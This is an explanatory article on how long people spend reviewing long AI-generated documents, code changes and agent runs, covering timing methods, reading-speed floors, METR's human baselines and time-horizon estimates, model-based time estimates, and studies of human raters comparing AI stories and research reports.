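# How long people take to review long documents, code changes and agent runs

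## What review time is and how it is measured

Review time is the time people spend judging work before they accept it, reject it or send it back. It has become a subject of its own because AI systems now produce reports, programs and analyses faster than anyone can read them. One software developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reported drafting a 90-page document with AI in 20 minutes and finishing it, review included, in two days instead of two weeks. The two days are elapsed time, so we can't tell from them whether the review took two hours or sixteen.

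Review time matters for training because AI companies commonly have people compare or score outputs, then adjust the model towards whatever scored well. In 1,000 hours, reviewers can make 12,000 judgments at five minutes each, or 250 at four hours each. As outputs get longer, reviewers either make fewer judgments or hurry, and hurried reviewers reward work that looks good at a glance.

The time needed for review also constrains evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers still treat human judgment as the gold standard for long generated texts. Researchers also use it to check the AI judges that are taking over part of the work. If the human judgments are rushed, both the evaluations and the checks are less reliable.

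In everyday use, review time helps determine whether handing a task to an AI system saves time. Suppose a share p of the system's outputs is good enough, the reviewer always judges correctly, and a person redoes every rejected output from scratch. If a review takes a fraction r of the time the task itself would take, the expected human time is r + (1 − p) of the original, so delegation saves time only if r is smaller than p. With a system that succeeds half the time, delegation takes more time than it saves if a review takes more than half as long as the task. In practice, a flawed draft is often worth repairing, which improves the result, but reviewers also miss errors, which worsens it.

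### Active time, calendar time and the review ratio

Suppose an agent hands in a data analysis at 9:00 on Monday. The analysis would have taken a skilled analyst eight hours without AI. The reviewer opens the file on Tuesday afternoon, works on it for 40 minutes, returns to it at 10:00 on Wednesday and approves it at 10:20.

Active review time is the time a person spends examining the output, here 60 minutes. Calendar review time runs from submission to decision, including waiting, here 49 hours and 20 minutes. Production time is the time a skilled person needs to do the task without AI, here eight hours. The review ratio is active review time divided by production time for the same task, here 1/8, or 0.125. None of these measures includes the agent's running time.

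Active and calendar time can change independently, and Meta has experimental evidence of this. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes two measures that the company keeps for each proposed code change: the time reviewers spend on its review page, and the time it spends waiting for review or under review, excluding periods when its author is reworking it. When authors had asked a whole team for a review, the experimenters picked one of three suitable people at random and assigned the review to that person. The second measure fell by 11.6%, but time on the page did not fall significantly, so the gain came from less waiting.

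The review ratio needs care because its two times often come from different people and are measured in different ways. An error that affects both times by the same proportion cancels, but an error in only one distorts the ratio. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is useful because it includes both times for the same tasks.

### How people record the time

Software can log when a reviewer opens a file, switches windows or types a comment. These logs are easy to collect and precise to the second, but they record only what happens on the screen. The measured time is too long if the reviewer takes a break with the page open, and too short if they print the document or check a source in another program.

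*TurkScanner* (Saito, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of timing the same tasks, using 84 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. A browser extension recorded the time from accepting a task to finishing it, the time the task's tab was in focus, and the time on a timer that workers started and paused with a button. Afterwards the workers picked the most accurate figure or typed in their own. They chose the start-to-finish time for 50% of tasks, the button timer for 33%, the tab-focus time for 10% and their own figure for 7%. Using tab-focus time to measure reviews is therefore risky, since reviewers usually have to leave the page to check a claim.

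The button did less well than the researchers expected, possibly because workers hardly ever paused it. The timer ran without a pause in 6,948 of the 7,037 tasks on which they used it. But the median task took about two and a half minutes, so workers seldom had much reason to pause. A two-hour review offers many more chances to step away and forget the timer.

Interruptions distort logged review times even in controlled experiments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs while an editor plug-in recorded their actions. The researchers had told the developers not to take breaks during a review, but still discarded 13 of the 72 timings as evident measurement errors.

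Researchers who time reviews with a stopwatch or a screen recording can subtract breaks afterwards. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) counts net time, from when the reviewer opens a code change to the end of the review, minus pauses. On a recording, a reviewer thinking about a hard paragraph looks much like one who has left the room, so strictly removing idle time also removes some thinking time and lowers the estimate. Labelling recordings by hand is also laborious. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled 143 hours of developers' screen recordings by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds. They kept only 84 hours after dropping recordings that were broken, showed forbidden use of AI, or differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported.

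The same study is the best guide to how far one can trust self-reports. Times that people noted task by task were accurate enough to compare two conditions, but their general impression afterwards was wrong about which condition was faster. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half or so, and wrote down how long each task took. By those figures, AI made them 19% slower. On the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own figures and 25% by the length of the recordings. But when asked at the end how much AI had helped, the same developers estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

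This is a reason to discount survey answers such as the threefold median speed-up that participants reported to METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the developer study. METR also gives reasons to doubt answers of that size. One is that its own staff, who know about the gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

Review times in minutes are less reliable than comparisons between them. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) cites earlier research in which online workers overstated their working time by 38%. An error of that size would turn the 60-minute review above into 83 minutes and raise its ratio from 0.125 to 0.17. Rounding adds noise in both directions. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) discusses time logs that software engineers kept on their own work, in which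 the recorded lengths of interruptions bunch at round numbers. Rounding matters a good deal for a seven-minute review but hardly at all for a three-hour one.

Respondents also often report their review time in ranges. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of the research software engineers who responded reported spending up to five hours a week reviewing code. Converting this to minutes per review requires knowing how many reviews they did.

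AI agents have made self-reported times less reliable. In a later experiment by METR (2026), some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they did unrelated work while the agent ran. METR judged the time records unreliable for people who use several agents at once. Measuring how long someone spends reviewing the work of one of several agents will be difficult for the same reason.

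Review times can also be estimated from pay, but these estimates can be misleading. Huang, Fleisig and Klein paid Mechanical Turk workers $2.50 to complete their survey, based on $15 an hour and the time they expected it to take. That implies ten minutes, which is the researchers' forecast, not a measurement. Pay also affects how long people take. Reviewers on a fixed price per item earn more by going faster, and one worker told Huang and colleagues that very high prices cause rushing too, because everyone wants to finish as many tasks as possible before the batch runs out. Clients sometimes respond by setting a minimum time per answer, but workers reported that they then do other things until the minimum has passed, so the recorded time overstates the time they spent working. Hourly pay gives reviewers an incentive to take longer.

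Timing each task separately also leaves out the time between tasks. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) estimates this at about 4,600 of 103,000 hours, or 4.5%. Workers probably spent some of that time looking for the next task.

The last source is time stamps on code platforms, which are plentiful but are the poorest guide to active time. In *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analysed 569,914 code reviews and separated the time to the first response, the time to acceptance and the time until the change enters the code base. They estimate that, on one of the two platforms they studied, cutting the wait after acceptance, when the review is already over, could speed up the whole process by 29–63%. The literature they survey uses "review interval", "review window",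 "pull request latency" and other terms for such spans, so readers should check what "review time" measures in a given paper before comparing it with other figures.

Active time is not a fixed fraction of calendar time. In *The CESAW dataset*, calendar duration correlates only weakly with direct effort, and engineers finished just 45% of tasks on the day they started them. This was partly because of fatigue, since people could manage only about two hours a day of intense work such as inspection. If that holds generally, a six-hour review takes three days even if nobody has to wait for anything.

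Many studies of generated text may not record how long judges take. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers with human evaluations of long outputs against a list of 37 questions. Of these papers, 77% gave the number of judges and 29% gave information about payment. None of the questions was about how long a judgment took, so the audit does not show how often researchers report it.

### The parts of a review

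A reviewer has to learn what the task was, read the output, check it, decide, and write down the reasons. Few studies time these steps separately. Tufano and colleagues partly do so for code. Reviews without AI help took 42 minutes on average, including 12 minutes spent writing comments. The remaining half hour covers reading the code, running it and everything else. The reviewers found a median of half the faults that the researchers had planted, so a thorough review might well have taken longer.

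The parts of review time should respond differently to length. The time it takes to learn the task depends on the brief and on how well the reviewer knows the field. A specialist may need two minutes and an outsider an hour, and neither figure changes much if the report is twice as long. Reading time should grow in proportion to the number of words.

Checking time depends on how many claims need a source, or how many functions need a test run, and on how hard each one is to check. A longer output usually contains more of them, but a single proof step or statistical assumption can take an afternoon, while a thousand lines of routine code can be checked with one run of the tests. Some reviewers also check whether distant parts of a work agree with each other. The number of possible pairs of sections grows faster than the length, so a thorough consistency check could take more than twice as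 long when the document doubles in length.

Deciding takes a roughly fixed amount of time when the verdict is accept or reject, and longer when the reviewer must mark the work against a long rubric (a list of criteria). The time spent writing the reasons depends on how many faults there are to describe and how much explanation the process requires. A bad report can therefore take longer to review than a good one of the same length, unless it is bad enough to reject early.

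### Reading speed as a floor

Reading is the only part of review with a well-established rate. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The traditional figure of 300 is too high as an average.

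At 238 words a minute, a 10,000-word report takes 42 minutes to read. It takes 33 minutes at 300 words a minute and 57 minutes at 175. The 90-page document mentioned at the beginning would take about two and a half hours to read once at 238 words a minute, if it had 400 words to a page.

This is a minimum because participants read for comprehension or pleasure. Brysbaert left out experiments on proofreading and on studying a text to retrieve facts, which are closer to what reviewers do. Most participants were also university students reading in their native language, and people reading English as a second language are slower. Reading rates were no faster on short tests than on long ones, so the short tests probably didn't record a pace that people couldn't sustain. The minimum applies only to prose, and review times for code have to be measured separately.

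The other parts of the review come on top. With illustrative figures, let the reviewer of the 10,000-word report spend 15 minutes on learning the task and deciding, 42 on reading, 60 on checking twenty claims at three minutes each, and 10 on writing five comments. The total is 127 minutes, and reading is a third of it. A report twice as long, with twice as many claims and faults, would take 239 minutes, slightly less than double because the first 15 minutes stay the same. (Whether real reviews behave like this is a matter of growth exponents, which need data on outputs of many lengths.)

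In the papers that Mei and colleagues audited, the median sample size was 170 and the median number of judges was three. If three people each read 170 reports of 10,000 words, the reading alone would take a total of 357 hours.

The floor can also be used to check recorded times, because a reviewer who finishes faster has skimmed and left some of the text unread. Code review tools already apply this idea. Rigby and colleagues mention one that has tracked viewing time since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked at a change too briefly for its size. If the log shows 15 minutes on a 10,000-word report, an average reader would have read about 3,600 words, and even someone reading 300 words a minute would have read less than half the report.

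## How long people take to do the tasks themselves

Calculating a review ratio also requires a production time. Many of the measured production times for software and research tasks come from METR, which has paid people for thousands of hours of timed work. METR collected these times to measure AI systems by their time horizon, which is the production time of the tasks that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

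These studies mostly time people doing tasks. Programs score nearly all the work, so the studies rarely provide the review times needed to calculate a ratio of review time to task time.

### How METR times a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's procedure for timing people on tasks. METR recruits professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience, and tries to match them to tasks in their field. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing the same task faster than others.

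METR calls each timed attempt a baseline. It discards failed baselines and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which for three attempts is the cube root of the product of their times. It uses the geometric mean because one person can easily take several times as long as another, and a single slow attempt would dominate an ordinary average.

Suppose three people finish a task in 25, 60 and 144 minutes, and a fourth gives up after three hours. METR would discard the fourth attempt. The geometric mean of the other three times, which is the cube root of their product, is 60 minutes. The arithmetic mean is 76 minutes, or 27% more. The gap is similar in the real data, where METR says arithmetic means would raise the averages by about 25%. If reviewing this task takes 15 minutes, the ratio of review time to task time is 0.25 with the geometric mean and 0.20 with the arithmetic mean.

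METR then runs each AI agent on every task several times and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The fitted chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the task's production time, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% for any β. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If every production time were 25% too low, the horizon would also be 25% too low.

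### The tasks and their times

The original study used over 800 baselines, lasting 2,529 hours in total, on three sets of tasks.

The shortest tasks are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR staff did them in a web app whose timer started after the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. METR's usual set-up can add tens of seconds, which is far longer than a two-second task itself.

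The full HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) benchmark has 189 tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. Its 563 human baselines took more than 1,500 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of the tasks. HCAST is the most useful of the three sets for review ratios because it has individual timings for many tasks that take minutes or hours.

RE-Bench consists of seven research problems in machine learning, each with a time limit of eight hours. METR told people to get the best score they could within the limit, and set the bar for AI agents at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Eight hours is not strictly a production time, because it is a limit and because people could use AI tools.

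People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. (An appendix lists the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks alone, which gives 62%.) On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues computed a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the people themselves, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task.

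Some of the recorded time has little to do with the work itself. The researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer. This affects review ratios because a reviewer new to the task has to read the instructions too. Suppose reading the instructions takes five minutes, doing the task takes another five and checking the answer takes one. The recorded time is then ten minutes, so the review ratio is 6/10 for a reviewer new to the task and 1/10 for one who already knows it.

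This overhead may also help explain a pattern that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). Longer tasks are generally harder for AI systems, but among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, production time hardly predicts difficulty.

David Rein, the lead author of HCAST, said on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost more, but baselines account for a larger share of the cost as tasks get longer. Four attempts at a task that takes a working month of 167 hours would cost $66,800 at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour. If half the attempts fail, getting four successes would cost twice as much.

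### Estimated ranges on SWE-bench Verified

Many benchmarks have estimates instead of timings. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real issues in open-source software. Annotators sorted the issues into four groups by how long they thought a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

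Kwa and colleagues checked these estimates with seven baselines on six issues. Four of the issues were in the under-15-minute group, and people took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix them, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. The researchers had been using 3.9 minutes for this group, about an eighth of the time these people took. On the two issues in the one-to-four-hour group, people took between two and three hours, as the annotators had expected.

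Six issues are too few to correct the estimates for the whole benchmark. Part of the gap also comes from differences in experience, since the annotators assumed an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code and the people METR timed had not. But without a real timing, the ratio of review time to production time for an easy SWE-bench task is close to meaningless. A four-minute review would take as long as the fix according to the annotators' estimate, but only an eighth as long according to METR's timing.

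### Contractors and maintainers

People who already know the code finish tasks much faster. METR gave issues from one of its own repositories to the people who maintain the code and to outside contractors. On the four issues that both groups tried, the maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and the contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, which made the contractors 5 to 18 times slower. Two of the contractors' four solutions still needed changes or had small flaws.

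METR also timed people as they scored solutions to these issues, so this is one of the few parts of the time-horizon work with times for both doing a task and reviewing it. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a solution, and contractors took 8. Maintainers' scores were also more consistent, correlating at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors.

One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81 minutes. At the average review pace, a maintainer's review would take 70% as long as the maintainer's own fix, but only 4% as long as the contractor's. Both figures are probably too high, since easy issues were quicker to score. To decide whether delegation saves time, we should compare the review time with how long the person who would otherwise do the task would take. A maintainer who could fix this issue in 5 minutes would save little time by delegating it.

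METR acknowledges on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its times reflect people with little context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, and that they probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their day-to-day job. It argues that the benchmark tasks are self-contained, so prior knowledge of a project should matter less than it did on the repository issues. That seems right for HCAST, but it also means that HCAST times are a poor guide to how long an experienced employee takes on familiar work.

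### Objections to the baselines

Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who fail are often the ones who would have needed longest. In the example with four people, the fourth gave up after three hours. If that person had finished at that point, the geometric mean would have been 79 minutes instead of 60, and they would actually have needed more than three hours.

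METR replies that many failures reveal little about the task. Rein told AXRP that people sometimes fail because they have never used a particular tool, because the infrastructure breaks or because they get bored. The bonuses also gave people a reason to quit hard tasks early and move on to ones they were more likely to complete. Survival analysis is a statistical method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. It could extract some information from the failures, but Rein thinks this would need more attempts per task.

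*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests how large the bias might be. It found that taking failed attempts into account raises AI time horizons by 28–47%. If production times rise by the same proportion, review ratios fall by 22–32%. This correction is substantial but much smaller than the difference between contractors and maintainers, which raises the ratios when the reviewer knows the project well.

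Measured times for individual tasks are also imprecise because people differ in how long they take. According to the same reanalysis, an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian say each task usually gets about four attempts. If the factor of 2.3 is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, four successful baselines give a standard error of about a factor of 1.5, so a task with a measured time of 60 minutes could easily have a true average of 40 or 90. With only two successes, the standard error is a factor of 1.8.

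Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that timing only the people who succeed at a task hides how few people can do it. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure, because other benchmarks already cover it and AI systems often have the knowledge but still fail at longer pieces of work. Expertise matters a great deal for review, though, because a two-minute solving time is little help in estimating how long the check will take someone who first has to learn calculus.

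Critics have also objected that METR's suite has few tasks in the range where AI systems were improving. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best systems in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in that range. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

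METR has since enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in version 1.1, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But METR has timed people on five of these long tasks, down from six, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in the whole suite have a production time from an expert instead of from successful baselines.

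METR replies to this last problem that even being off by a factor of two on many of the tasks wouldn't change the doubling time of AI time horizons much, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR acknowledges that if it has systematically misjudged the long tasks, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

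I think this reply works for the trend and fails for review ratios.

A trend averages over many tasks, but any error in a single task's production time carries over in full to the ratio between its review time and production time. Someone who wants to know how long it takes to review a particular 10-hour task therefore needs to know whether the task really takes 10 hours.

### Tasks longer than a working day

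METR has warned on its time horizons page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. It added the warning together with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that version's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

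To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. With only five tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Human times for long tasks are also poorly supported, because so few of those tasks have baselines. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that even the enlarged suite is nearly saturated.

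Long tasks are hard to time. Rein mentions that they need people with more specialised skills, who charge more and still fail more often. So we have the fewest measured production times for the outputs that take longest to review.

METR published a newer set of evaluations in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on how well public models do work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The longer times are estimates, so they don't fill the gap in measured production times.

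METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the experiment didn't measure how long the task takes without it.

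### Letting AI models estimate the time

Timing people who work without AI is also getting harder because fewer people want to work that way. In METR's follow-up experiment, some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to estimate how long tasks take. GDPval uses times reported by professionals, and two other projects use estimates from AI models.

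In February 2026, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts of the result. METR told GPT-5 to ignore failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

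METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members had estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one had estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, occasionally further off, and mostly higher. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But nobody had timed these tasks without AI, so the check only shows that GPT-5 roughly agrees with people's guesses. The SWE-bench baselines show that such guesses can be far off for short tasks.

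METR divided the estimated time tasks would take without AI by the time people spent on them with AI, and found that tasks went about 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person. It considers these figures a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

METR measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Each window counts only once, which is useful when someone runs several agents at the same time. The method is less suitable for measuring review, because reading the agent's code for half an hour without typing leaves two or three windows uncounted, while typing a single word counts as ten minutes.

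Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the production time of each of 7,524 code changes from April 2025 to June 2026, and used the median of the three estimates. Epoch gave each model a description of the change, some statistics and a sample of the edited code.

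The three models' estimates agreed closely on which changes took longer, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but much less on how long they took. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If two estimates for a change are two hours and five hours, the ratio of a 30-minute review to the time needed to make the change is 0.25 or 0.10. Using the median of the three estimates makes the result less erratic, but it can't remove an error that all three share.

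When Epoch AI had the models reason more about 20 randomly chosen changes, the median estimate moved by only about 10%. Giving them the full code and tools to read other files made almost no further difference. This shows that the estimates are stable, but Epoch AI has no real times to check their accuracy against. It also warns that METR's check doesn't apply to these estimates, because Epoch AI's models see code changes instead of full transcripts.

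The estimates are good enough to detect large shifts. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with output that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later, though the first figure represents only about two of 101 days. The estimates are much rougher for review ratios, and METR has suggested testing its method against a randomised experiment.

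Even accurate estimates could not substitute for METR's baselines. Both projects ask the models to estimate the time for an engineer who already knows the code, while the HCAST contractors were new to each task. On METR's own repository, people new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it.

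## Rating long answers and checking their claims

People review long texts mainly by reading the whole text and giving it a rating or rank, or by checking its claims one by one. An overall rating may take little longer than reading the text. Checking every claim can take many times as long, so reviewers often check only a few.

The studies below give times for reviewers but not for a person writing the same stories or reports, so we can't calculate the ratio of review time to writing time. We can instead compare the review times with how long the text takes to read. At 238 words a minute, the average for English non-fiction, 1,000 words take 4.2 minutes to read.

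### Overall judgments

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. They saw the two stories in each pair side by side, in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, then picked an overall favourite. They couldn't declare a tie. The students wrote 112 optional comments across 420 comparisons. The researchers logged the time spent on each pair.

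The median comparison took 5.2 minutes. The stories averaged 534 words, so a pair had about 1,070 words, which works out to 4.9 minutes per 1,000 words. An earlier version of the paper describes the stories as 450 words long, which would make it 5.8 minutes per 1,000 words. Individual students' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes per comparison.

| | Minutes per pair | Minutes per 1,000 words | Words per minute |
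|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest student's median | 1.8 | 1.7 | 593 |
| Reading only, at the average rate | 4.5 | 4.2 | 238 |
| Median of all comparisons | 5.2 | 4.9 | 205 |
| Slowest student's median | 7.0 | 6.5 | 153 |

Someone reading at the average rate would have had about 43 seconds left for all six choices, or seven seconds each. Stories may be a little quicker to read than non-fiction, but there was hardly time to reread. That may be enough time to decide which story one prefers, but it would not be enough to check any of the claims in a research report.

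The fastest student's time of 108 seconds is enough to read only 540 words, or about one of the two stories, even at 300 words a minute, which is fast for an adult. The researchers kept this student's answers because the student was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace, and because leaving the student out changed the preference rates by at most 1.9 percentage points.

These reasons are weaker than they look, because people can also skim at a steady pace, and removing someone who answered at random would barely change the results. The models trained to reason before answering won 55.2% of the overall votes. If one of the seven students had flipped a coin for each vote, removing that student would have raised the figure to about 56.1%.

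The fast student wasn't choosing at random, since they preferred GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o in 16 of 20 pairs in one part of the study. But people who skim can also have consistent preferences. Of the surface features the researchers measured, sentence length correlated most closely with the group's votes, and a reader can notice short sentences at a glance.

The pay also rewarded speed, because each student received a fixed $100 for the 60 pairs. That is about $19 an hour at the median pace. The fastest student averaged 131 seconds a pair and so earned about $46 an hour, while someone working at the slowest student's median pace would have earned $14 an hour.

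On average, two students gave the same answer 53.8% of the time, barely more than the 50% that coin flips would give. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07. All seven students had the same overall favourite in three of the 60 pairs, compared with about one expected from coin flips.

Averaging the judgments of more readers improves reliability, but slowly. If r is the reliability of one reader's judgment, the average of k readers has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The researchers put the reliability of their seven-reader averages at 0.33, meaning that a third of the variation in those averages reflects real differences between the pairs. That implies an r of about 0.066. To reach 0.60, they would have needed about 21 readers, who together would have spent nearly two hours on one pair of short stories.

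An earlier study that used the same criteria reached an agreement of 0.60 with just five readers. Its stories differed more in quality, and its readers rated them on a five-point scale instead of choosing between two. So low agreement doesn't have to mean that people hurried, because some pairs are so close in quality that even careful readers will disagree.

Research reports take longer to compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts took 45–50 minutes on average to compare three reports that different AI systems had written in answer to the same research question. They read the reports one at a time, then awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. The five experts hired for the study all had graduate degrees, four of them in computer science.

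Ranking three reports at once saves reading. Each ranking gives three pairwise comparisons, which works out to 15–17 minutes per comparison. In separate sessions, the experts would have had to read every report twice or remember it from the previous session.

Hwang and colleagues give the time per comparison, not per word, so the rate depends on how long the three reports were. Someone reading at 238 words a minute covers 10,700 to 11,900 words in 45–50 minutes. If the experts read everything at that pace, the reports averaged at most about 4,000 words. If the average was 2,000 words, reading all three would take 25 minutes, and the whole comparison would take 7.5 to 8.3 minutes per 1,000 words, about twice as long as reading alone. If it was 3,500 words, reading would take up almost all of the experts' time.

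Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which makes 400 sessions and 300 to 333 hours. At the average pay of $31 an hour, the ranking cost roughly $10,000.

The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs, if cases where one saw a tie and the other saw a winner count as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues say agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit. This can't be right as described, because half credit would raise agreement to only 77.5% even if every disagreement were of this kind. Full credit would fit the figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

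Agreement also depended on which systems the experts were comparing. They agreed 73.1% of the time on pairs from the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of the six systems, but 55.3% of the time on pairs from the top two. The procedure was the same in both cases, so a study can get higher agreement by including a bad system. It is therefore risky to conclude from higher agreement that a study with longer reviews had better reviewers.

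### Checking claims

To check the claims in a text, someone first has to split it into statements that a reviewer can judge separately. The sentence "The Marlow bridge, a design by Ana Ruiz, opened in 1932 and was then the longest in Europe" makes three claims: that Ruiz designed the bridge, that it opened in 1932, and that it was the longest in Europe at the time. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "it opened in 1932" becomes "the Marlow bridge opened in 1932".

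The reviewer then looks up each claim and records whether the evidence supports it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures accuracy as the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports. A biography with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, scores 75%.

Claims differ a lot in how long they take to check. A reviewer can confirm the opening date in an almanac in seconds. For the claim about the longest bridge, the reviewer has to find a list of European bridges in 1932 and decide whether "longest" refers to the main span or to the whole structure.

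When a report cites sources, reviewers can check whether each source supports the claim, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true. Researchers commonly report citation recall, the share of claims that their sources fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. If a report makes ten claims with two citations each, and the sources fully support seven claims but only 12 of the 20 citations support their claims, recall is 70% and precision is 60%.

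Hwang and colleagues had their experts do such checks in a longer version of the comparison. The experts again read three reports on one question, and ticked every passage that was irrelevant to it as they read. They rated on a five-point scale whether each report covered everything they expected, and also rated its informativeness, background, organisation and flow. They then picked five to eight claims central to the report and judged whether the citations supported them, using the evidence that came with the report. At the end they ranked the three reports as before. The whole task took 90 minutes on average.

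That is 40–45 minutes more than the plain ranking took, and the experts checked 15 to 24 claims in that time. If all the extra time went on checking claims, each one took between 1.7 and 3 minutes. The real figure could be lower, because the experts also had to give the other ratings. It could also be higher if they read faster because they knew the subject. They chose questions close to their own field or wrote their own, whereas the plain ranking used random questions.

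These times are short because the experts didn't have to split the text and the reports supplied excerpts from their sources. A reviewer who has to find the source, get access to it and locate the right page will need longer.

Checking every claim would take much longer still. If a 3,000-word report makes one claim every 25 words and each takes two minutes to check, checking all 120 would take four hours, compared with 13 minutes to read the report. Checking a sample would save time, and the experts' five to eight claims per report were already a sample.

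The experts picked which claims to judge, and these often differed from the ones judged by the AI model that Hwang and colleagues were testing as a reviewer. This made the two sets of results hard to compare. In a follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the model had also judged. They agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. When they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient.

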